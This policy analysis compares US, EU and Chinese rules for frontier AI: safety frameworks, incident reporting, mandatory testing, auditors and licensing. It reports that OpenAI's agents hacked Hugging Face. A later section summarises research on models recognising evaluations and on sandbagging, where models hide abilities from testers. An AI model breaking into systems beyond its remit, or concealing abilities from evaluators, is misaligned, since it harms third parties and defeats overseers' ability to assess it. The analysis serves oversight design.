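A law that requires developers to keep the promises in their published safety frameworks can reward cautious drafting more than cautious development. Suppose one laboratory's framework contains 20 specific promises, such as giving outside testers four weeks with each model, and another's contains four vague ones. If each promise has an independent 2 percent chance of being broken in a given year, the first laboratory has about a 33 percent chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.98^20), and the second has about an 8 percent chance. The first laboratory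 is about four times as likely to break the law, even if its models are safer, so its lawyers would have good reason to suggest deleting some promises.

Developers can easily delete commitments from their safety frameworks under SB 53. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause development, even if that commitment had been in the framework the law requires. The company would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't require the justification to be good. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a developer could weaken its framework first and explain afterwards.

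The law and public scrutiny limit how vague a framework can be. It must address all ten topics, and a regulator could argue that a promise to "consider appropriate measures" does not describe an approach, especially in New York, where the description must be detailed. Customers and journalists can also compare published plans and embarrass the company whose plan is weakest. Fines are small relative to these companies' revenue, so they probably encourage vagueness less than the fear of lawsuits and bad press does.

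The main argument for letting developers write their own plans is that nobody yet knows what a good one should contain. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may lock ineffective practices into law, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by relying on the companies' expertise and making them disclose what they do, so that the disclosures can inform better rules later.

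That argument is strongest for the details of testing, which change with each generation of models, and weaker for basic matters such as protecting weights from theft, for which ordinary cybersecurity standards already exist. The AI Act takes a middle course, requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and mitigate systemic risks, but leaving much of the detail to the code. A developer that faithfully followed a poor plan could therefore still violate the Act.

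### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's first year was disappointing as a source of evidence about incidents. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, California officials said the event did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. A break-in at another company does not fit easily into any of the law's four kinds of incident.

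OpenAI did notify EU authorities. But GovAI notes that the EU regime doesn't require an independent investigation, and that the inquiries into the hack were voluntary and limited in scope. The public learned of this year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, not from SB 53's reporting system.

Ziosi and colleagues published their report in November, a year after SB 53 passed, and regard the law as a critical first step. They write that some risks have become real since then, including models finding and using unknown software flaws, and conclude that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They leave basic questions open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. One member of the group has since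 joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, so the group has inside knowledge of the subject, but its views should be read with some care.

There is little evidence on the frameworks themselves. When the legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law sets ten topics for every framework but no common standard, so two frameworks can have the same headings and very different tests. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It assessed the statute days after the law took effect, so it cannot show how companies have behaved since. Reason Foundation's *California’s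 AI law works by staying narrow* favours the law's limited scope but raises the concern that reporting could become an administrative formality.

The state receives the internal-use summaries in confidence, so some useful information may exist that the public can't see. California's first yearly report on incidents, due from January 2027, may show roughly how many developers have reported. It may not contain much more, because anonymising reports from five to ten companies means removing most of the informative detail. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments for the yearly review of which developers SB 53 covers. That review does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble over Hugging Face.

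### California's proposed changes

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including a wider list of reportable incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom presented it on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The report is not binding (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*), and the legislature would have to pass its proposals.

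The largest change would be to the framework. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. California would then move from enforcing each company's own plan towards enforcing a common minimum. Developers could still promise more than the minimum, but they would still have an incentive to promise little beyond it. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the state, would check compliance and give regulators their unredacted findings, so officials would see more than they will under the Illinois law.

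According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report's proposals would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. In the example above, the laboratory would have to tell California by Friday afternoon, a day before it had to tell New York and Illinois. The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, because without it neither deadline would have applied to the Hugging Face hack. Legislators have yet to write the wording that will determine whether the new definition covers a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

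Another proposal would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This could give officials early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human input. But developers could easily understate the total. If an engineer uses an AI agent to write half the code for an experiment, it is unclear whether to count the computing power for the experiment or only the power that ran the agent. The state would need a common counting rule before it could compare companies or notice changes from year to year.

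Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign them.

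## Mandatory testing and who carries it out

SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests, as long as it describes them. A testing duty limits that choice by specifying which dangers a company must test for, who does the testing, or both. In Europe, the AI Act already imposes such a duty on developers of the most capable models. In the United States, Tam lists mandatory evaluations before release among the federal proposals that have not yet become law. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 focus more on a company's conduct than on its models.

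### What the law has to fix

If a statute required developers to "test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release", a company could comply by asking a half-trained model fifty chemistry questions. The table uses invented examples to compare loose wording with wording that an inspector could check.

| What the law must fix | Loose wording | Wording an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
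| Risks | "Dangerous capabilities" | Breaking into a defended company network without human help |
| Version | "The model" | The finished model, first without its safeguards and then with them |
| Access and time | "Reasonable access" | 30 days, with full records and permission to retrain a copy |
| Failing result | "Unacceptable risk" | Success on any of 10 listed tasks within 20 attempts |
| Consequence | "Appropriate measures" | No use inside or outside the company until a retest |

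The list of risks should be short enough that somebody can build a good test for each one. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, covers a much broader range. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the government would estimate the likelihood of incidents ranging from loss of control to serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. A tester can ask a model to attack a copy of a power company's network, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will weaken competition, which depends on markets at least as much as on the model.

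The version of a model that testers examine matters because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters on top. Testers who see only the public version can learn how well those safeguards hold, but not what a thief could do after stealing the weights and removing the safeguards. Lawmakers also have to decide when a changed model needs a new test. The FRONTIER Act leaves this to a Commerce Department official, who would have 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial" modification, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

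The only federal testing period so far is voluntary. The executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release, and an earlier draft reportedly set a 90-day window, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*. A testing period is of little use without adequate access, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make developers hand over code, training data and weights on request. Hatheway (2026) adds in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that outside auditors need computing power, which private companies largely control. A law could therefore require developers to provide testers with computing power as well as the model.

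The definition of a failing result needs the most care, because small choices in how a test is run can reverse the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in task on one attempt in ten. A tester who allows one attempt has a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while a tester who allows 20 has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20). The same model would usually pass the first test and fail the second, so the law or the regulator has to set the number of attempts before testing begins. Otherwise the developer and the regulator will argue about it afterwards, with a release date at stake.

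Finally, failing a test must have consequences. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight, and CAISI's position illustrates her point. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the agency tests frontier models and has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to it. A law could require the developer to publish the failure, fix the problem and retest, or wait for official permission to release. The last option would make testing part of a licensing scheme.

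### Three possible testers

The developer is the cheapest tester and usually the most skilled. Its engineers know how they built the model and can start testing during training. But they work for a company that loses money with every week of delay. Developers can still do the testing if someone else sets the rules. Hatheway notes that drug companies run their own clinical trials, but under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration sets. The equivalent for AI would be a test protocol that a public body writes and raw results that it can inspect, but SB 53 provides neither.

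A private body licensed by the state can pay competitive salaries and build up experience across several developers. It is also easier to replace than a government agency if it does poor work. Its weakness is that, in most proposals, its income comes from the companies it judges.

Government testers don't depend on the developer for money, and they can use secret material. Some of the evaluations in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be classified, which makes sense for a test of nuclear weapons knowledge. But government testers answer to politicians, and a president who likes one developer and dislikes another has an interest in the test results of both. Transformer reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, the researcher chosen to lead CAISI, four days into the job, partly out of dislike of his former employer, Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its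 assessments.

The British government's AI Security Institute shows that a public tester can do useful work without legal powers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Transformer. The institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, so the difference reflects resources more than the American testers' ability.

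Governments should probably combine these options. The developer could run most of the tests under a public protocol, a licensed body could repeat a sample of them, and the government could run the tests that require secret information. Deciding what the outsider should judge is harder.

### Following the plan and judging the plan

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what it promised in its own safety framework. An adequacy judgement assesses whether the promises, and the safeguards behind them, are good enough. Suppose one laboratory promises outside testers two weeks with each new model and gives them 15 days, while another promises four weeks and gives them three. The first passes a compliance audit and the second fails, although the second laboratory's model had more testing. Someone judging adequacy would ask whether either company gave testers enough time to find anything.

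Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a contractor for a yearly compliance audit. The contractor will compare the company's unredacted records with its framework and write a report. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this requirement the main difference between SB 315 and the California and New York laws.

The auditor can discover that a promised test never took place, which someone reading only the published framework could not. This improves on California's law. But the auditor doesn't have to run any tests on the model, and a vague framework gives the auditor little to check. If a company promises to "consider" outside testing, the minutes of one meeting may be enough to show that it did. Legislators could easily reduce this problem by requiring auditors to list every commitment too vague to verify.

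According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit and publish the report with redactions. The report would also go to the Commerce Department, the Attorney General and any state attorney general who asked to take part. Developers' frameworks would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department, so a company could not pass the audit by following an almost empty framework.

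A very large frontier developer would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time and would assess the company continuously instead of once a year. It could hire specialists for parts of the work but would remain responsible for all of it. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order. The developer would face penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation.

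This two-part design is recent. A June discussion draft from the same sponsors would have had licensed auditors check compliance every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). IAPP reports that the draft also gave the auditors a liability shield. The July bill made the compliance audit yearly and put the adequacy judgement in a separate section.

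An IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a permissive benchmark. Suppose a model should bring $40 billion in benefits and has a one in five chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes on a simple comparison of expected values, though few people would call a one in five chance of disaster acceptable. The developer would also supply much of the evidence about benefits, because it has the sales forecasts. A better benchmark would cap the probability of disaster whatever the benefits, although IVOs would struggle to estimate that probability.

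The summary describes a duty to retain an IVO and a referral when danger is imminent, but no duty to fix safeguards that the IVO finds inadequate when the danger is not yet imminent. An IVO could presumably report the same weakness month after month while the model stayed on sale. A deadline for correcting inadequate safeguards would close this gap.

On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary of the bill, but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards.

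### Two California designs

The 2025 version of California's SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would instead have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would have proposed its own method for judging whether a developer had reduced risk to an acceptable level, and the attorney general could have withdrawn the designation if the method became outdated or the body lost its independence. Certification would have been voluntary, and the incentive to seek it was a stronger defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

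The bill therefore offered companies a reward instead of imposing a duty. This might produce better standards than a statute could, since several certifiers could try different methods and revise them quickly. It might also lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier, because every certificate would give them the same protection in court. The design depends on an attorney general who notices lenient certifiers and removes them.

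AB 1405, a bill by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan from the same year, would require anyone who audits AI systems under a state law to enrol first with the Government Operations Agency, which would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The bill would not require any developer to undergo an audit, so it would matter only alongside a law that did, as a way to exclude auditors with a bad record. California's November report treats licensed IVOs as something the legislature has yet to create, so the state still has to choose between these designs or combine them.

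### Government evaluators inside the company

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want the government to do the testing. They released an outline of their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November, and the text of a discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill among the three main federal proposals. Beyer says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors are still seeking comments, so the details may change.

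Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three proposals to be the one that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The other two proposals, FRONTIER and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, leave the evaluation to independent verification organizations (IVOs).

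| Scheme | Who checks | What they judge | After a bad result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Contractor the developer hires | Whether the company followed its framework | Report to the state | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Independent auditor | Whether the company followed its framework | Published report | Bill, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Licensed IVO | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Referral within 72 hours if danger is imminent | Bill, under revision |
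| SB 813 (California) | Private body the state designates | Whether the developer meets that body's standard | No certificate | 2025 bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Whether the model meets government standards | Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |

Evaluators who work inside a company can see a model while engineers are still changing it, and they can ask staff why a test was dropped. An outside tester who receives a finished model for 30 days can do neither. But evaluators based at a company may come to see problems the way its staff do, or hope for a job there. American bank regulators, who have long stationed examiners in the largest banks, have faced the same criticism. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though each move makes it more likely that one developer's secrets will reach another.

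Some of this has industry support. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. These evaluators could be private bodies, whereas the SAFE draft's would work for the government.

### Limits on the growth of capabilities

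The most unusual provision of the SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs is easier to enforce. Suppose CAISI told a company that its next training run could use at most twice the computing power of its last one. An inspector could check this against the company's chips before the run began. But if better algorithms also doubled what each operation achieved, the next model would be trained with four times the effective computing power, and the limit would slow progress much less than it seemed to.

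A limit on capabilities measures the right thing but is harder to apply. Suppose the limit were a ten-point rise a year on a fixed set of tests. The company would learn its score only by training the model, and might spend a billion dollars on something it could not use. To avoid this, it would have to train in stages, test at each stage and stop when it reached the limit. CAISI would need new tests whenever models came close to full marks on the old ones, and would have to decide how many points on the new tests equalled ten on the old. A company close to the limit would also have a reason to run the tests in ways that understated its model's abilities.

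Requirements for human oversight need numbers too. Suppose a rule requires an engineer to approve every experiment an AI agent proposes, and the agent proposes 500 a day. In an eight-hour day, the engineer has less than a minute for each. The company would be following the rule, but the approvals would provide little oversight. CAISI would have to limit the number of proposals per reviewer or define what a review involves.

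Amodei's outline includes a simpler measure, a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. An inspector can check a date more easily than a rate of growth. But a waiting period wouldn't limit the size of the next step, so it complements a limit on the rate of growth.

Hashim considers the timetable the SAFE draft's biggest problem. The Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, government evaluators would arrive in September 2028.

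### When the audited company pays

Under the Illinois law and most of the private schemes, the developer pays its own auditor, and an auditor who is too critical may not be hired again. Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA. This would prevent bonuses for good results, but evaluators could still fear losing next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing, a ban on material misrepresentations and a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry.

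The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required the most polluting plants to undergo a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. Under these rules, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

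Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the main air pollutant. Repeat measurements put the share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by honest error. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to wrongly report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

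The trial shows that audits can become unreliable when firms choose and pay their own auditors, and that changing who chooses and who pays can largely fix this. It doesn't show which of the changes caused the improvement, because the treated plants received them together. The regulator also punished extreme polluters, and honest reports would probably have had less effect if nobody had acted on them.

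The incentive is the same in AI and may well be stronger, because the market is so small. If three IVOs share six clients equally, an IVO that offends one client risks losing half its income. A Gujarati auditor who lost one factory could look for another among hundreds.

The repair is harder to copy in AI audits. A pollution auditor measures a chimney's emissions against a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement to check it. Compliance audits of AI developers are fairly similar, because a second auditor can check whether outside testers really had four weeks with a model. Judgements of adequacy are different, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, and no repeat measurement can settle it. Paying IVOs for agreement with a second opinion would reward them for guessing what the second expert would say.

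Random assignment and central payment carry over better than paying auditors for accuracy. The state could collect a fee from each developer, assign an auditor at random and rotate auditors every few years. New York and Illinois have set a precedent for the fee by making covered companies share the cost of their registration schemes. With only a few qualified auditors, the draw would have to exclude any with a recent job or investment at the company. Developers would object, with some reason, to giving their secrets to an auditor they did not choose, but banks and drug companies accept much the same from public inspectors. Illinois could make this change before its first audits in 2028.

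### What a test can prove

Even an honest and competent tester can show that a model has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test network once, it has the ability, but if it fails, the tester knows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that amount of time. Someone else may succeed a month later with better software around the same model.

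Part of the difficulty is that ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If a tester sends a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence (the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). The model might then answer up to 10,000 of every million such requests from users. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the tester would need to send about three million requests and have them all refused. These figures also assume that users ask in the same ways as the tester, which determined attackers will not.

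Models can also behave differently in a test than in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while humans scored 0.92. A model may recognise a test without cheating on it, and the models in the study are now well behind the frontier. But the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of researchers for governments, found that models had more commonly become able to tell tests from real deployment and that reliable testing before release had become harder.

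A model that hides an ability on purpose is "sandbagging". In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train some models to underperform and asked a second team to find them, which it could not do reliably. Questioning the models failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Further training worked much better, and a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Because the models were trained to sandbag, the experiment cannot show how often models do so without such training. The results are still a strong reason to let testers retrain a copy of the model, which a developer could otherwise refuse as too intrusive.

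Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If she is right, a fixed set of tests will provide weaker evidence just as more laws begin to rely on it.

Legislators can allow for this in how they treat the results. A failed test should trigger the next duty on its own, since it is good evidence that the danger exists. A passed test should count only for the version, tools and conditions that the tester examined, and should expire after a fixed period or a substantial modification. It should not protect a company from lawsuits over a danger that the test was too weak to find. SB 813 had this problem because it attached legal protection to a certificate. A regulator should also be able to act without a failed test, because a model that hides its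 abilities would pass.

The law could also require the regulator to check the competence of an IVO or agency before it certifies anything. The regulator could give it several models, one of them secretly trained to hide a dangerous ability, and see whether it identifies that one. A tester that fails could still report dangers it finds in other models, but nobody should rely on it to declare a model safe.

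## Licensing and approval before release

A safety test has the most force when a developer cannot release a model until an official has accepted the result. This is licensing, where the law forbids an activity until the state permits it. American law allows the release of frontier models by default. A developer that has published what SB 53 requires may release its model whenever it likes, and an official who objects must find a legal power to stop it. People who say Washington already licenses models informally are describing pressure and the use of powers meant for other purposes, not a legal requirement for approval.

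Some proposals resemble licensing but work differently. The FRONTIER Act would license the private organisations that assess developers, WLRN reports, but developers would need no permission. California's SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but would have left that judgement to the developer. The governor vetoed the bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", under which no evidence of safety would be enough to obtain permission.

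### The company and the model

A company licence depends on whether the organisation can protect its model weights, shut a system down and report incidents, whereas model approval depends on what a particular model can do. If governments only licensed companies, a well-run laboratory could release a model that no outsider had examined. Model approval alone would not stop a careless company from training a dangerous model and using it internally for months, because the company would need permission only for release.

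Licensing companies would also take much less work than approving individual models. With five to ten frontier companies, an office that renewed licences every three years would decide two or three renewals a year. The number of model approvals would depend on what counts as a new model. If ten developers each released one major model a year, the office would receive 10 applications, or 120 if every monthly update needed approval.

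Governments could also require permission before training. The outline Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 30 November includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further, according to Common Dreams. Regulators can't test a model before it is trained, so they would have to base their decision on the company's security and plans.

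### One application, from filing to revocation

Under a hypothetical statute, a laboratory that already holds a company licence applies on 1 March for approval of a new model.

The developer files its test results on a published list of dangerous tasks, the raw records behind them, a report from an outside tester and a copy of the model that officials may retrain. The licensing office has 10 days to reject an incomplete file. It accepts this one, and the 60-day review starts on 11 March, so the decision is due on 10 May.

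On 5 April the office discovers that the laboratory tested the model's hacking ability with outdated software tools, and asks for a repeat. The review period pauses until the new results arrive 14 days later, so the deadline moves to 24 May. The statute has to limit such pauses, or an office that wanted to avoid a decision could keep requesting tests indefinitely.

The office can approve the model, approve it with conditions, or refuse it with written reasons. On 20 May it approves the model with conditions. The laboratory may offer the model only through its own servers, must restrict the strongest hacking functions to verified security firms, and must report every month on attempts to defeat its safeguards. The approval ends after 18 months, or earlier if the laboratory substantially modifies the model.

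In September a researcher shows that a simple trick gives anyone access to the restricted functions. The office suspends those functions the same day, hears the laboratory's side within 15 days and lifts the suspension once a fix passes a retest. If the laboratory could not fix the problem, the office would revoke the approval and the laboratory would have to switch the model off. Hospitals and banks may have built software on it, so the statute should give them time to move to another model unless the danger is imminent.

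### Who has to prove what

When the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether the model can be released. For example, a developer's tests might find no dangerous ability, while government testers suspect that better tools would reveal one. The model stays off the market if the developer must show that it is safe, but the developer can release it if the government must show that it is dangerous.

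The developer should bear the burden of proof because it holds the records and can produce more evidence at any time. But no test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a statute that demanded such proof would let an official refuse any model. Dividing the burden would be fairer. The developer would have to complete specified tests and score below specified limits, and the office would then have to approve the model or explain, with evidence, why those results were not enough.

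Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a "duty of care" that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also debating what role federal courts would have when the government wanted to block a release. Companies could challenge the decision in court, but negotiators had not settled how the process would work.

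Whether the Secretary would need a judge's order to block a model is unsettled. If so, the developer could release the model while the case continued, and a ruling might come too late if anyone could already download the weights. If the Secretary's order took effect at once, the company would have to sue and wait for a ruling before releasing the model. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules, so the draft may matter mainly as a template for later bills.

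### What happens when the office says nothing

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961. If she had let the 60 days run out, the company could have sold thalidomide in the United States. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's express approval before sale, along with substantial evidence that a drug works.

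The FDA must approve a new drug before it is sold, but it still treats silence as consent to human trials. A company may begin testing 30 days after it files its plans, unless the agency orders a hold. A similar split would suit AI. A developer could give a model to a few hundred monitored users unless the licensing office objected, but would need express approval to release it generally or publish its weights.

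In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal that would apply the more lenient rule to release itself. The proposal centres on a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

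If an office can properly review 6 models a year and receives 10, a rule that approves applications when the office misses its deadline lets 4 models through each year without a full review. Developers might also file at busy times to improve their chances of avoiding one. If a missed deadline counts as refusal instead, the unreviewed models wait in a queue. After two years 8 would be waiting, and clearing them would take 16 months even if no more arrived. Neither rule makes up for a shortage of reviewers, but automatic refusal delays developers instead of exposing the public to models that haven't been fully reviewed, and developers are better placed to lobby for a larger budget.

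The FDA's history is a better guide to deadlines and burdens of proof than to what an AI test should contain. Developers change their models every few weeks, so a model doesn't stay the same after approval as a drug does. And unlike drug trials, which measure what happens to patients, tests of a model for hacking or weapons knowledge only estimate what a determined attacker could do with it.

### The MONITOR Act and other plans for Congress

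Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. This Congress ends a month after that, so he will probably have to reintroduce the bill next year.

Schiff (2026) had argued earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that legislation must require every AI company to have truly independent monitors inside it to evaluate and report risks. He called the idea one of the most promising suggestions. In October he said that federal officials should establish protocols and monitors so that models develop safely, according to MeriTalk.

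A system in which monitors evaluate models and report on them is a licensing scheme only if the law makes a favourable finding a condition of release. Without that condition, a developer with a bad report can still release the model and risk a fine, a lawsuit or an emergency order. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, action taken after release may come too late.

Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a developer could not release a model without the audit, the auditor's approval would work much like a licence. Cantwell is the top Democrat on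 the Senate Commerce Committee and could become its chair again.

Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes the fullest licensing scheme in Congress. She released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October but has not introduced a bill. Her office explains in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) that every AI company would need a federal charter, modelled on national bank charters, to do business in the country. The government would shut down companies that refused the terms or broke them. She argues that AI harms can spread too fast for enforcement after the event, and that fines do not repair the damage or deter further offences.

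The framework combines both kinds of permission. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones from a new National AI Charter Authority. Charters would need renewal every 10 years. Developers of high-risk systems would also have to show in isolated government facilities that their systems are safe, and get federal approval before release. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could directly order an emergency shutdown. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls the loss of a charter a "corporate death penalty".

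Approval by Congress would be the weakest part of this design. A company would have no charter until lawmakers acted, and lawmakers have no deadline for deciding. A start-up valued at $900 million could apply to the authority, but if investors raised its value to $1.1 billion a month later, it might have to start again in Congress. A company whose charter expired during a deadlock might have to close unless the statute extended the old charter. An agency applying published criteria would be more predictable, and a court could review its reasons.

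Many of the conditions also have little to do with dangerous models. Charter holders would have to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate, stay out of search and social media, and choose between owning AI infrastructure and owning AI systems. Jayapal confirms in Saxena (2026), *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, that Amazon Web Services would have to make that choice. Supporters see these conditions as the main attraction because they think market power is a cause of the safety problem. But the conditions give companies and their allies many more reasons to oppose the bill, and they could delay the safety tests, which might pass sooner on their own. The framework also leaves "AI company" undefined, so the number of charters the government would have to issue is not yet known.

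Licensing remains a minority position, since the state and international rules that CSIS compared mostly ask developers for safety frameworks rather than requiring permission.

### China's filing system

China has controlled the public launch of some generative AI services since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. Under Article 17, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content.

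The law describes this as filing rather than licensing. The Measures incorporate the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which allow a company to file up to ten working days after its service begins. In practice, companies wait for clearance before opening a chatbot to the public. They apply through the CAC's provincial office with their own security assessment, information about their training data, lists of blocked keywords and sets of test questions. Provincial officials examine the application and then send it to the CAC's national office.

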